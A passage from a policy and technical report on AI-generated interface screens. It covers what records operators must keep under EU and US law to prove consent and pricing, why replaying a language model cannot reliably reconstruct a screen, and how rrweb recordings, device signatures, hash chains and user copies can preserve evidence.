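Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the question, the potential for harm and the likelihood that the user will misunderstand. A model seems well suited to this, since it can use plainer words with a worried parent than with a nurse.

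Wording affects understanding. In a 2009 study of prescription labels, Davis and colleagues found that people understood 89% of instructions that named parts of the day, such as "morning", but only 53% of those that gave an interval in hours. Everyone can benefit from clearer wording like this, so an operator can use it in one fixed warning instead of having a model rewrite the warning for each reader.

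The case for personal tailoring is weaker. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined 57 studies of printed health messages tailored to individuals. The messages changed behaviour slightly more than the comparison conditions did, with an average correlation of 0.074. They mostly encouraged habits such as exercise or screening, so the result may not carry over to a warning that someone reads when they are about to take a medicine.

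The most useful way to adapt the calculator's warning is to apply the general limit to the user's own doses: "You have taken 8 tablets since 08:00. Do not take any more until 08:00 tomorrow." Ordinary code can fill in the numbers. The operator can add approved versions for other languages and for people who need a lower limit. The model may choose the language, but what the user enters should determine whether the lower limit applies, because a wrong guess by the model could be dangerous.

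The operator can then test each version with people before release. It might give them the calculator with eight tablets already entered, set the clock to midnight, and ask how many more tablets they may take and whether a cold remedy would be safe. Anyone who answers "two" to the first question has misunderstood the warning. The operator cannot run this test on a warning the model rewrites for each user.

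## Working out which records must be kept

Suppose Ana, the user in Vienna whose trial button mentioned payment, disputes the 14.99 charge six months later and says she never saw a price. The operator's database shows a button press from her account at 20:14, but nobody stored the screen. A generated page has no archived version to match with that entry, so the operator needs a record of what Ana saw.

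In the EU and the United States, record-keeping duties come from separate laws on privacy, contracts, securities and AI. Neither has a general law that requires companies to store every screen. Some of these duties can be met with a log entry and a copy of the template (the reviewed design that every user gets), while others require a copy of the individual screen.

### Proving consent under the GDPR

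Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, gave the example of a company keeping information about the session in which the person agreed, documentation of the consent process at that time, and a copy of the information the person received. The board added that pointing to a correctly configured website is not enough. By the same reasoning, an operator could not prove consent by showing that it had instructed its model to ask for it properly.

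France's data protection authority suggested in 2020 that companies keep a dated screenshot of each version of a cookie consent screen. This works well for a locked component, because the operator needs only the template, its version number and a log entry with the user's choice. If the model writes the consent request, every user gets a different version, and the operator needs a record of the screen each user saw.

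Orange Romania, a phone company, kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on a ticked box in their signed contracts as proof that they had agreed. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to prove the customer's active consent, and that the contract did not prove it if the company's staff had ticked the box before the customer signed. A database entry reading "consent: yes" has the same weakness if the operator cannot show whether the user or the model ticked the box.

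The GDPR does not specify how many years a company must keep proof of consent. The company needs the proof for as long as it relies on the consent. After that, the board says the company may keep the proof only as long as strictly necessary to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

### A copy the customer can keep

The Consumer Rights Directive requires an online seller to confirm the contract on a durable medium. For a service such as streaming, the confirmation must arrive before the service begins. It covers the price, the length of the contract, how to end it and the right to withdraw. Content Services, a company that ran a download site, emailed customers a link to its terms. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that this did not meet an earlier version of the duty, because the company could change the linked page.

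The confirmation email can be a template that doesn't reproduce the plan picker, as long as ordinary software fills in the terms of the actual contract. However, an accurate email does not prove that the price stood above the button when Ana pressed it, and under the directive the trader bears the burden of proving that the customer received the required information. An operator with a locked trial offer can meet that burden with a record of the component's version and the data it displayed. If the offer is not locked, the operator needs a record of the individual screen.

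The directive sets no retention period for the trader's own copy, so the sensible period depends on how long customers can bring claims. In Germany they usually have three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose. If the trader did not tell the customer about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period is 12 months longer than the usual 14 days.

Since July 2025, California has required businesses that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to keep verification of the customer's consent for at least three years, or for one year after the contract ends, whichever is longer. The law does not specify what form the verification must take. For a generated offer, a timestamp alone would be weak verification because it does not show what the customer agreed to.

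### Confirming how much an agent may do alone

For AI agents that buy things, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add a record confirming, on a durable medium, how far the user lets the agent act alone. According to Dolejš, users who want to confirm only some purchases could also set how long that choice remains valid.

Suppose Ana lets an agent spend up to 20 a month without asking her, until 30 June. If the agent starts a 14.99 streaming plan in July, she can use her emailed confirmation to show that its permission had run out, without relying on the operator's database. This email can also be a template, as long as it states the option, the limit and the end date. But the email can only repeat what the operator's server stored. If a misleading label led Ana to press the wrong option, the email would confirm the wrong choice, so the operator should also keep the version of the settings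 screen she used.

Ana could change the setting at any time, so the current setting does not show what applied on the day of a purchase. The operator therefore needs a dated history of the setting. It would be sensible to keep each entry until nobody can dispute the last purchase made under it.

The confirmation would not replace other records. The law firm William Fry notes in Legal 500 that consumers would keep their legal rights even if they let an agent buy everything without asking them. When software acts for both buyer and seller, Article 27 would relax the rules on what information the consumer must receive. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not apply to an agent that buys shares.

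### Brokers must keep the communication itself

US securities law comes closest to requiring firms to keep a record of each individual screen. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or themselves, must keep copies of all communications they send about their business. They must keep these copies for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

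Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sorts communications by audience. Written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication". A qualified supervisor must usually approve it before use, and the firm must keep a copy and record the dates of first and last use. Written material for 25 or fewer retail investors is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise and keep but need not approve in advance.

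Suppose a broker's AI assistant generates a comparison of two funds for one customer. The comparison appears to be correspondence, so the firm must keep the version it sent, and a template is not enough. Correspondence does not need advance approval, which is convenient for the firm but odd as policy, because a page that no person has read gets less review than a brochure. If the model produces nearly the same comparison for 30 customers in a month, the firm may have to treat it as a retail communication. Rule 2210 has no test for how similar two generated screens must be to count as the same communication.

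FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for the first time. It suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted a sharper emphasis on keeping chatbot communications and a reminder to review the disclosures and nudges in mobile apps. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, explains that the retention rules apply to AI-generated content. A chatbot's output may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it.

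A transcript may capture everything that matters in a chatbot conversation, but it would not show the layout of a generated screen. Layout can make the same words misleading, for example by placing a risk warning below a large "Buy" button. Rule 17a-4 requires a copy of the communication, so a firm that stores only the words risks breaking the rule.

Failing to keep a required record is itself a violation, even if the customer lost nothing. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms with record-keeping failures, largely over staff messages on private phones and apps, and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. In the EU, investment firms must keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

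### The AI Act asks for events

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Breaches carry the same maximum fines as breaches of the transparency rules in Article 50.

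These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The plan picker is in neither group, but the paracetamol calculator could be in the second if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

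The act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It does not require a picture of the screen, and a copy of the template would not satisfy it. For the calculator, the logs should at least show which version ran, what dose it offered and whether the check on the warning passed. An operator could meet that standard and still be unable to show a court what a patient saw. The six-month minimum may also be too short, because an operator that kept its logs only that long could have deleted them before Ana complained about her charge.

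### Who loses when no record exists

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is missing. Suppose the operator has no record of Ana's screen, and she complains that she never agreed to personalised adverts, that she never saw the renewal price, and that a false timer rushed her into the trial.

The operator loses on the adverts, because the GDPR requires it to prove consent. It probably loses on the price too, because the Consumer Rights Directive requires it to prove that it gave the required information. But Ana will probably lose on the timer, because someone who alleges a misleading practice usually has to show that it happened, and her only evidence is her memory.

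The 2005 directive on unfair practices only partly helps her. It lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat a claim as false if the trader cannot. The operator would then have to prove that the offer really ended in ten minutes, but only after somebody had shown that the timer was on the screen.

An operator therefore has good legal reasons to keep a record of the price and the consent box, and a reason to delete whatever the model wrote around them, which is where dark patterns are most likely to appear.

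In the United States, a company that wants to enforce its terms must prove that the customer agreed to them. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon said it had emailed new terms to its delivery drivers. The Ninth Circuit found no evidence that the email had adequately told them of the change, so the older terms applied. When the FTC alleges deception, the burden of proof is on the FTC.

US companies must also preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A federal court may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company that lost it, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. These rules do little to help a customer whose screen the operator never stored.

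### Should the burden shift to traders?

Consumer groups want operators to bear the burden of proof in disputes such as the one over the timer, but they differ on when it should shift. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would make businesses prove compliance once consumers signal potential misconduct. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* would shift the burden when manipulation is plausible, because companies hold information that users lack. In a 2026 position paper, EDRi goes further and asks traders to prove fairness by design and by default.

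A policy brief from DSA Observatory (2026) argues that companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of a service, and that when there are signs of such a practice, the trader should have to explain it and disclose the relevant evidence. The argument is stronger for generated screens than for the websites the brief mostly discusses, because Ana cannot make her plan picker appear again, whereas a customer who suspects a fixed page is unfair can go back and photograph it.

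DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, replies that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance". With generated screens, companies would probably record everything that every user sees, which would harm users' privacy. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, written for the trade group CCIA, Peters (2026) repeats the industry complaint that the act would duplicate existing rules, but those rules do not let Ana prove that she saw a false timer.

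A conditional rule would address most of the concern about over-compliance. If a customer plausibly described a misleading screen that led to a purchase, the operator would have to produce the screen or lose the dispute. Operators would then have reason to keep screens that lead to purchases, but not every quiz and chart. Some customers would falsely claim to have seen a timer, but few would do so over a 14.99 purchase.

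According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission asked for views on such a change, which would reverse the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining the information to prove wrongdoing. The proposal appears to leave the general burden of proof unchanged. The outline in the Commission's explanatory memorandum lists new rules on dark patterns, personalisation, contracts and other subjects, but no such reversal.

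The proposal would make the legal part of a case easier. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the proposed digital fairness chapter would automatically count as unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the new blacklist because requiring regulators to establish unfairness through complex assessments has produced poor results. An authority would still need to show what was on the screen, which may be harder than the legal part when only one person saw the page.

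EU product law has already gone further. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once an injured person has made a plausible claim. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. Someone harmed by a generated dose calculator could therefore be in a much stronger position than Ana, even if neither has a copy of the screen.

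### Why an operator cannot keep everything

Storing every screen indefinitely would settle many disputes, but it would breach the GDPR. The law's data minimisation principle limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle requires the company to delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose. The European Data Protection Board warns that even the duty to prove that users consented should not lead to excessive data processing.

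Generated screens raise this problem more sharply than fixed ones because they can include personal details. An archived checkout template contains nothing about Ana, but her generated plan picker might have the heading "Cheaper plans while you look for work" because she mentioned losing her job. A stored paracetamol calculator contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data.

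Users can ask for copies of their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction and can include extracts from documents if people need them to understand the data. Ana could use this right to get her screen record before deciding whether to complain, if the operator still has it.

Users can also ask for erasure. The operator may refuse to erase records it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, but this does not justify keeping the rest of the conversation. The operator should therefore store proof of purchase and consent separately from the surrounding generated material, so that it can delete that material and keep the proof.

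A court order can also override an operator's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims by news publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Similarly, an operator that stores a million screens as evidence for its own use may have to keep them longer than planned because of another party's lawsuit.

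### Wiretap suits over session replay

In the United States, a company that records the visit as well as the screen also risks being sued. Session-replay software captures a visitor's clicks, scrolling and typing so that the company can watch the visit later. ("Replay" here does not mean running a model again.) Visitors have sued many companies that use this software under state wiretap laws, especially California's, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

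In one of these cases, *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man filled in a form for an insurance quote while software from another company, ActiveProspect, recorded what he did. The software was meant to document visitors' agreement to receive marketing calls. He accepted the privacy policy only at the end of the form. In an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit held that California's law requires consent before the recording starts, so accepting the policy afterwards was not enough.

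More recent rulings have favoured companies. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's visit to a pet-supply site. The same court held that she could not sue in federal court because she had not shown a concrete harm. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in 2024 that the state's wiretap law does not clearly cover tracking people's browsing on a website. Neither decision stops a Californian from suing in state court.

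California's law exempts the parties to a communication, so many cases depend on whether the software vendor counts as an outsider. An operator can reduce the risk by storing screens on its own systems or by using a vendor that cannot use the data for its own purposes. It should ask users for consent before recording begins and leave out text they typed but never submitted. The consent request should be a fixed screen, because a generated one would start another dispute about what the user saw.

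### Records for the plan picker

In the streaming example, the operator could reasonably compromise by keeping the whole generated offer if the user starts a trial and deleting it soon afterwards if the user does not. The 30 days in the table is an example that the operator would have to justify.

| Item | Duty behind it | Retention period | Privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price, terms and button as the user saw them | Consumer Rights Directive: the trader must prove that it gave the required information | No fixed period; until claims expire, usually about three years in Germany | Links a named person to a purchase |
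| Text, timers and recommendations that the model added | No specific duty, but useful evidence if the user alleges a dark pattern | As above if the user starts a trial; otherwise 30 days | May reveal income, tastes or family circumstances |
| Emailed contract confirmation | Consumer Rights Directive: durable medium | No fixed period for the operator's copy; until claims expire | Contains a name, an address and contract details |
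| Consent to use viewing history for adverts | GDPR Article 7(1) | While the operator relies on the consent, then only as long as legal duties or claims require | Low for the choice alone, high if the operator stores the viewing history with it |
| Consent to automatic renewal in California | State subscription law | Three years, or one year after the contract ends, whichever is longer | Links a named person to a purchase |
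| The user's setting for how far an agent may buy alone | Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 26: durable medium | Not yet law; sensibly until disputes over the last purchase under the setting expire | Reveals spending limits and habits |
| AI system logs | None under the AI Act, because the plan picker is not high-risk | As long as engineers need them to find faults | Prompts may contain sensitive details |
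| Full recording of clicks and typing | None | Best not to record | Wiretap claims, and capture of words that the user deleted before sending |

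## Recording a screen so that it can be reconstructed

Six months after Ana pressed the trial button, the operator can show what was on her screen only if it recorded enough at the time. It can record at several points between her prompt and her display. The table starts with the method that requires the most guesswork.

| What the operator keeps | What it proves | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
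| The prompt and settings, for a later replay | What the operator asked the model to do | What the model wrote and everything that happened afterwards |
| The generated code with its data and images | What the operator's server sent | What the user's device did with it |
| The page's structure and each change to it | Which text and controls were on the page, when they appeared and which one the user pressed | The exact look |
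| A screenshot from the user's device | How the visible part looked at one moment | Anything off the screen, and what happened before and after |
| A signature from the user's device | That the user approved a particular short text | Everything around that text |

A signature is the hardest record to dispute, but it covers only a sentence or a few fields, so an operator that wants to show a whole offer has to combine methods.

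### Why running the model again fails

The operator could store the prompt, which takes very little space, and run the model again whenever a customer complains, but the new screen will probably differ from the one the customer saw.

Random sampling is one reason the same request can produce different screens. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "Start" a probability of 60% and "Continue" 40% as the first word on the trial button, two runs will produce different words 48% of the time. Under EU law, that word can decide whether the customer has to pay.

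Developers used to have two ways to reduce this randomness. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable token, and a fixed "seed" makes the random draws repeat. When OpenAI offered a seed, it warned that "Determinism is not guaranteed" and that it might change its serving systems a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that answers often varied somewhat even when the seed and the system identifier matched.

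The seed and temperature settings are both disappearing. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer asked why OpenAI's newer interface had no seed setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its developer interface, and its recent models reject non-default values even through older versions.

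Even at temperature 0, the arithmetic can vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this problem from random sampling, which a seed can make repeatable. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Ana's page can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at 20:14. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the page from that different token.

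### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured how large this effect can be. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

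A generated page is longer, so it has more points at which it can diverge. At about four characters per token, 40 kB of page code is about 10,000 tokens, ten times the length of these answers.

The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

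Later work has reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it was about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) checks the output and redoes parts that do not match. This can be limited to requests that need repeatable results, so an operator could use it for purchases and let quizzes vary. *CoRun* (2026) is designed to avoid most of the slowdown by changing how the server schedules requests.

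The fix removes only the variation due to batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that answers can also change when the server splits the model over a different number of chips. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the type of chip matters too. A simpler cause they found was the date, which the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts into the prompt, as Google's prototype does. When their tests ran over two days, this alone changed up to 37.6% of the results.

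### Retired models and new search results

Changing the arithmetic doesn't help if the model is no longer available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. The company preserves the weights of its retired models, but requests to them fail. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and its April 2026 image model in February 2027, after less than ten months. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. But customers can often bring claims for years, and the model may not be available that long.

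The model's sources change too. If it searched the web for streaming prices when Ana asked, a replay six months later will find the prices on the day of the replay. The operator could store the original search results and feed them back to the model, but it would then be storing nearly everything except the page, and keeping the page as well would take little extra work.

Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced a model's internal calculations down to the last bit without slowing it down. This requires a log of the chip type, the exact weights, how the server divides the model among its chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. If the model samples at random, the log also needs the sampling settings and the seed. The method failed for a few compressed models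 whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could keep such a log, but one that rents a model usually cannot, because the provider does not disclose the batch size or the chip type.

Cooper and colleagues argue that finance, healthcare and law need to replay a model's exact responses for audits. To show what a customer saw, storing the response takes fewer resources than replaying it and does not require the old model to still be running. Exact replay is more useful for checking whether a stored response is genuine.

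### What stored code leaves out

An operator that stores the generated code can reconstruct the screen without the model. It should store the code after its own software has repaired common faults, because the unrepaired version may never have reached the user. Even then, the reconstructed screen can differ from the one the user saw.

Pictures are the most obvious gap in an archive of the page's code, because the code in Google's prototype contains only their addresses. If the operator opens the archived page six months later, the browser requests each picture again and may get a newly generated one, which might lack a "Today only" badge that the original contained. The operator therefore has to keep the image files it served.

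A similar gap arises when tool results go straight to the browser, as in the system of Leviathan and colleagues. A live price could appear on Ana's screen without being in the code the model wrote, so the operator needs to log the data it sends to each page.

When a page is streamed, people can start using it before the model has finished generating it. The archive will contain the finished version, including, for example, a renewal price that may have appeared only after the user pressed the button.

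The user's own device accounts for the remaining differences:

- On a narrow phone, the price may fall below the bottom edge of the screen.
- If a font fails to load, the browser substitutes another, which may be wider and push the price onto a second line behind a banner.
- A browser extension that blocks adverts may hide a box because its code resembles an advert.
- Automatic translation may replace "Start trial, then pay 14.99 a month" with German wording that nobody at the company has read.

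It would be harsh to hold an operator responsible for a label that the customer's browser translated, but the operator can make that argument only if its record shows that the browser changed the text.

### Recording the page's structure with rrweb

A browser holds a page as a tree of elements, such as headings, boxes and buttons. The open-source tool rrweb copies this tree, then records each change and when it happened. rrweb's *Serialization* (2018) explains that the tool numbers every element and, when the user clicks one, stores that element's number. An investigator can therefore identify which element the user clicked and look up its wording at that moment.

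During playback, the tool repeats the changes it recorded instead of running the page's original scripts, so a countdown timer shows the same numbers the user saw. The tool also saves details that the page's code does not contain, such as what the user typed into a field or whether they ticked a box. The operator may need a record of the tick as proof of consent.

Translation and many extensions change the tree, so rrweb usually captures their effects, which stored code cannot show. By default, according to its guide, rrweb saves styling but not images, fonts, drawings made by scripts or the contents of frames from other sites. An outside company's template in MCP Apps may run in such a frame, and rrweb would then have to run inside the template too. If the page is still loading, recording normally starts only when loading has finished, so it could miss the first moments of a streamed page.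 The operator should change these default settings before relying on rrweb's recordings as evidence.

rrweb is session-replay software of the kind that has led to wiretap suits in the United States, so the operator should obtain consent before recording. By default rrweb masks only passwords, but the operator can also hide other text fields from it. To record a single offer, the operator can use rrweb's separate snapshot package, which copies the page once, instead of recording continuously.

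### Screenshots and device signatures

A screenshot is the best evidence of how the page looked. An investigator can use it to check whether the price was pale grey or black and whether a banner covered it. The screenshot does not show the text below the edge of the screen, the labels a screen reader announced or the control the user pressed.

A web page cannot capture the user's screen without asking permission, although a phone app can generally capture its own window. A website operator can instead open the stored page on its server, in a browser set to the size of the user's screen. The resulting image shows what a similar device would have displayed, and the operator should describe it that way to a court.

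Screenshots, code and rrweb recordings all pass through software that the operator controls, so a customer has to trust the operator not to alter them. A signature from the customer's device requires less trust. The device uses a secret key to compute the signature from a particular text, and anyone can check that the two match. If the operator changes a word of the text, the check fails.

*Secure Payment Confirmation*, from W3C, the main web standards body, comes closest to this for websites. The browser controls the dialog that asks the user to approve a payment, so a model that writes the page cannot redesign it. W3C explains that the user's authenticator, such as a fingerprint sensor or security key, then signs the details. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation* lists the signed fields as the payment method, currency, amount and payee. For a free trial the amount is zero, so the signature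 could be genuine without proving that the user knew about the 14.99.

Android's Protected Confirmation would suit the trial better because an app can choose the short message that the user approves, such as "Start trial, then pay 14.99 a month until you cancel." Special hardware on the phone displays the message and confirms that the user approved it, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

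The feature may not last. Johnson's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* marked it for retirement because phone makers found it expensive to maintain and few app developers used it. Bires's *Merge "Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"" into main* later undid that change. An operator cannot assume that its customers' phones support the feature. Neither system signs the generated page around the message, where a false timer or a misleading recommendation would appear.

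### Why the record must fix the moment of the click

A page can change within a second. Ben's button read only "Start free trial", so he had to learn the price from the line above it. Suppose his screen changed as follows.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20:31:02.1 | The price line and the trial button appear |
| 20:31:02.3 | A banner about a football match covers the price line |
| 20:31:03.4 | Ben presses "Start free trial" |
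| 20:31:04.0 | The banner closes and the price line is visible again |

If the operator saves the page at 20:31:05, its record will show a clear price and no banner. Ben will say he could not see the price when he pressed the button, and the operator will sincerely but wrongly contradict him.

To prevent this, the page should copy its own state as soon as the user presses the button, before the button's code changes anything. Many buttons immediately turn into a spinning wheel or a "Thank you" message, so a later copy would not show the original label. The device should then send the copy and the order to the server in a single request, and the server should refuse any order that arrives without a copy. If the device sent them separately, a lost connection could leave the company with a contract but no record of the screen.

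A copy from 20:31:03.4 would still not show how long Ben could read the price. He had only 0.2 seconds before the banner covered it. The record also needs to include when the price appeared and disappeared.

### What to record for the plan picker

*EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models build and revise interfaces over several turns. For each turn, its viewing tool brings together the request, the source code, the screenshot, the actions taken, the tool logs, the state of the server's data and the evaluation. An operator needs to link its records in the same way, because a screenshot is of little use if nobody can tell which order it belongs to.

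The following fields would be enough for the streaming trial. The values are examples for Ana's screen.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record number and account | 481, with an account code in place of her name | Which purchase does this concern? |
| Relevant part of the request | "Which plan has live football, and can I try it first?" | Did the user ask for anything unusual, such as a timer? |
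| Versions of the model, instructions and component catalogue | Three version numbers | Which other customers may have had the same fault? |
| Code as sent | The page after automatic repairs | What did the operator send? |
| Data and images | The standard plan at 14.99, from the merchant's 20:10 update, and two pictures | Did the screen match the merchant's offer? |
| Page at the moment of the click | A full copy of its structure, including any text or timer the model added | What did the page contain? |
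| Display | 390 by 844 pixels, text at 120%, translation off | Did the device alter the layout or wording? |
| Visibility of the price | In view from 20:13:51.0, uncovered, contrast 21 to 1 | Could the user see and read it? |
| Choices | Viewing-history box empty; pressed "Start trial, then pay 14.99 a month" | What did the user agree to? |
| Results of automatic checks | All passed, with the checker's version number | Did the operator's safeguards work? |
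| Server's response | Trial started and confirmation sent at 20:14:04 | What did the company do next? |

If the trial offer is a locked component, the operator can record its version number and data instead of most of the code, but it still needs the copy of the page as a record of any misleading text beside the offer. For disputes about how the screen looked, the operator can add a screenshot taken on the device or generated on its server.

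### Hash chains and trusted timestamps

An operator accused of misleading a customer has a motive to edit its records. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. For each entry, the operator's software calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The four-character hashes below are invented; SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters.

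| Entry | Content | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20:13:51: offer displayed at 14.99 a month | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 20:14:03: Ana pressed the trial button | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 20:14:04: trial started | b204 | e95a |

Suppose the company later charges Ana 19.99 by mistake, and an employee changes the price in entry 1 to match. The hash of entry 1 is now 31d8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch. A more careful employee would recalculate all three hashes and produce a consistent chain whose last hash is 9f40.

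A trusted timestamp also exposes a rewritten chain. When the original sequence ends, the operator sends its final hash, e95a, to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about Ana. The rewritten chain ends in 9f40, which does not match the signed hash. In the EU, a timestamp from a "qualified" provider carries a legal presumption that its time is accurate and the data are intact.

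One timestamp protects every earlier entry in the chain, so a busy service might request one a minute instead of one for every entry. If it requested one a day, an employee would have up to a day to rewrite the latest entries undetected.

The operator can still delete a customer's data if it stores them separately and puts only their hash in the chain. After the deletion, the hash remains and the other entries can still be checked. Someone might guess short content, such as "yes" or "no", by hashing both and comparing the results with the stored hash, so the software should add a long random number to the data before hashing and delete that number along with the data.

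None of this can show that entry 1 was true. If the software failed to detect a banner over the price, or the operator recorded a false price at 20:13:51, the chain would preserve the error. The chain also would not expose an operator that never recorded a screen, or one that kept two timestamped chains and presented whichever suited it.

Exact replay could test part of the first entry. An auditor with the model's weights and the log that Cankaya describes could regenerate the code and compare it with the stored version. Cankaya calculates that an auditor who checked 3,200 randomly chosen records this way would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in every 1,000. The method would reveal code that the model did not write, but it could not detect a banner that appeared only on Ben's phone.

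### What storage costs

In a hypothetical example, an operator generates a million screens a day, each with 40 kB of code. A screenshot takes 200 kB, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The example excludes pictures, backups and compression.

| What the operator keeps | Per day | Per year | Monthly cost of storing one year's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code for every screen | 40 GB | 14.6 TB | 292 dollars |
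| A screenshot of every screen | 200 GB | 73 TB | 1,460 dollars |
| Code and a screenshot for 3% of screens | 7.2 GB | 2.6 TB | 53 dollars |

The first figure is 1,000,000 × 40 kB × 365 days. An operator that kept records for three years would eventually store and pay for three times as much.

The totals depend heavily on what else each record contains. If each screen had 1 MB of unique pictures, the pictures alone would take up 365 TB a year. Recordings of page structure can also be large. Lightrun's *size of serialized DOM* reposted a developer's complaint that rrweb's first snapshot was ten times as long as the plain page code. At that ratio, one snapshot of every screen would take up 146 TB a year, although such repetitive data should compress well.

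Storing even 146 TB would cost only about 2,900 dollars a month at the assumed price. For a service of this size, privacy and security are better reasons than cost to keep less, because every stored screen may reveal something private and adds to what an attacker could steal.

### Keeping only the screens that matter

An operator can keep full records of screens on which people buy, consent, cancel or receive safety information, and only brief logs of the rest. But it may not know in time which screens will matter. For example, a comparison that hides the cheaper plan looks harmless until the user starts a trial two screens later.

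A temporary recording on the user's device can solve this. rrweb can take a full snapshot at regular intervals and discard older material. Its guide explains that with a five-minute interval, the software can always hold the last five to ten minutes. If Ana reaches a trial offer, the device sends the operator the screens that led to it. If she only looks at a chart and leaves, the device deletes the recording.

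The operator should save the record as soon as a user asks to cancel, refuse or withdraw consent, whether or not they finish. Saving screens only after a purchase or a final button press would miss someone who asks to cancel, sees four discouraging screens and closes the app without cancelling.

### Giving users their own copy

The operator can also give the customer a copy of the record, such as a PDF showing the screen, the wording and the time of the click. This would help most when a timer is false, because the customer usually has to prove it. The copy must come from the stored screen, because a standard confirmation email would include the price but not the timer.

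A customer could alter a PDF as easily as the operator could, so the operator should add the PDF's hash to its timestamped chain when it sends the file. If the two sides later produce different versions, a court can check which one matches the recorded hash.

Some people will not want the copy in their inbox. A plan picker headed "Cheaper plans while you look for work" could embarrass someone who shares an email account. The operator could send only the hash by email and offer the PDF as a download from the customer's account. A link alone would let the company replace the file, but Ana could use the emailed hash to check that the PDF she downloads six months later is the original.

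## Testing generated screens for dark patterns

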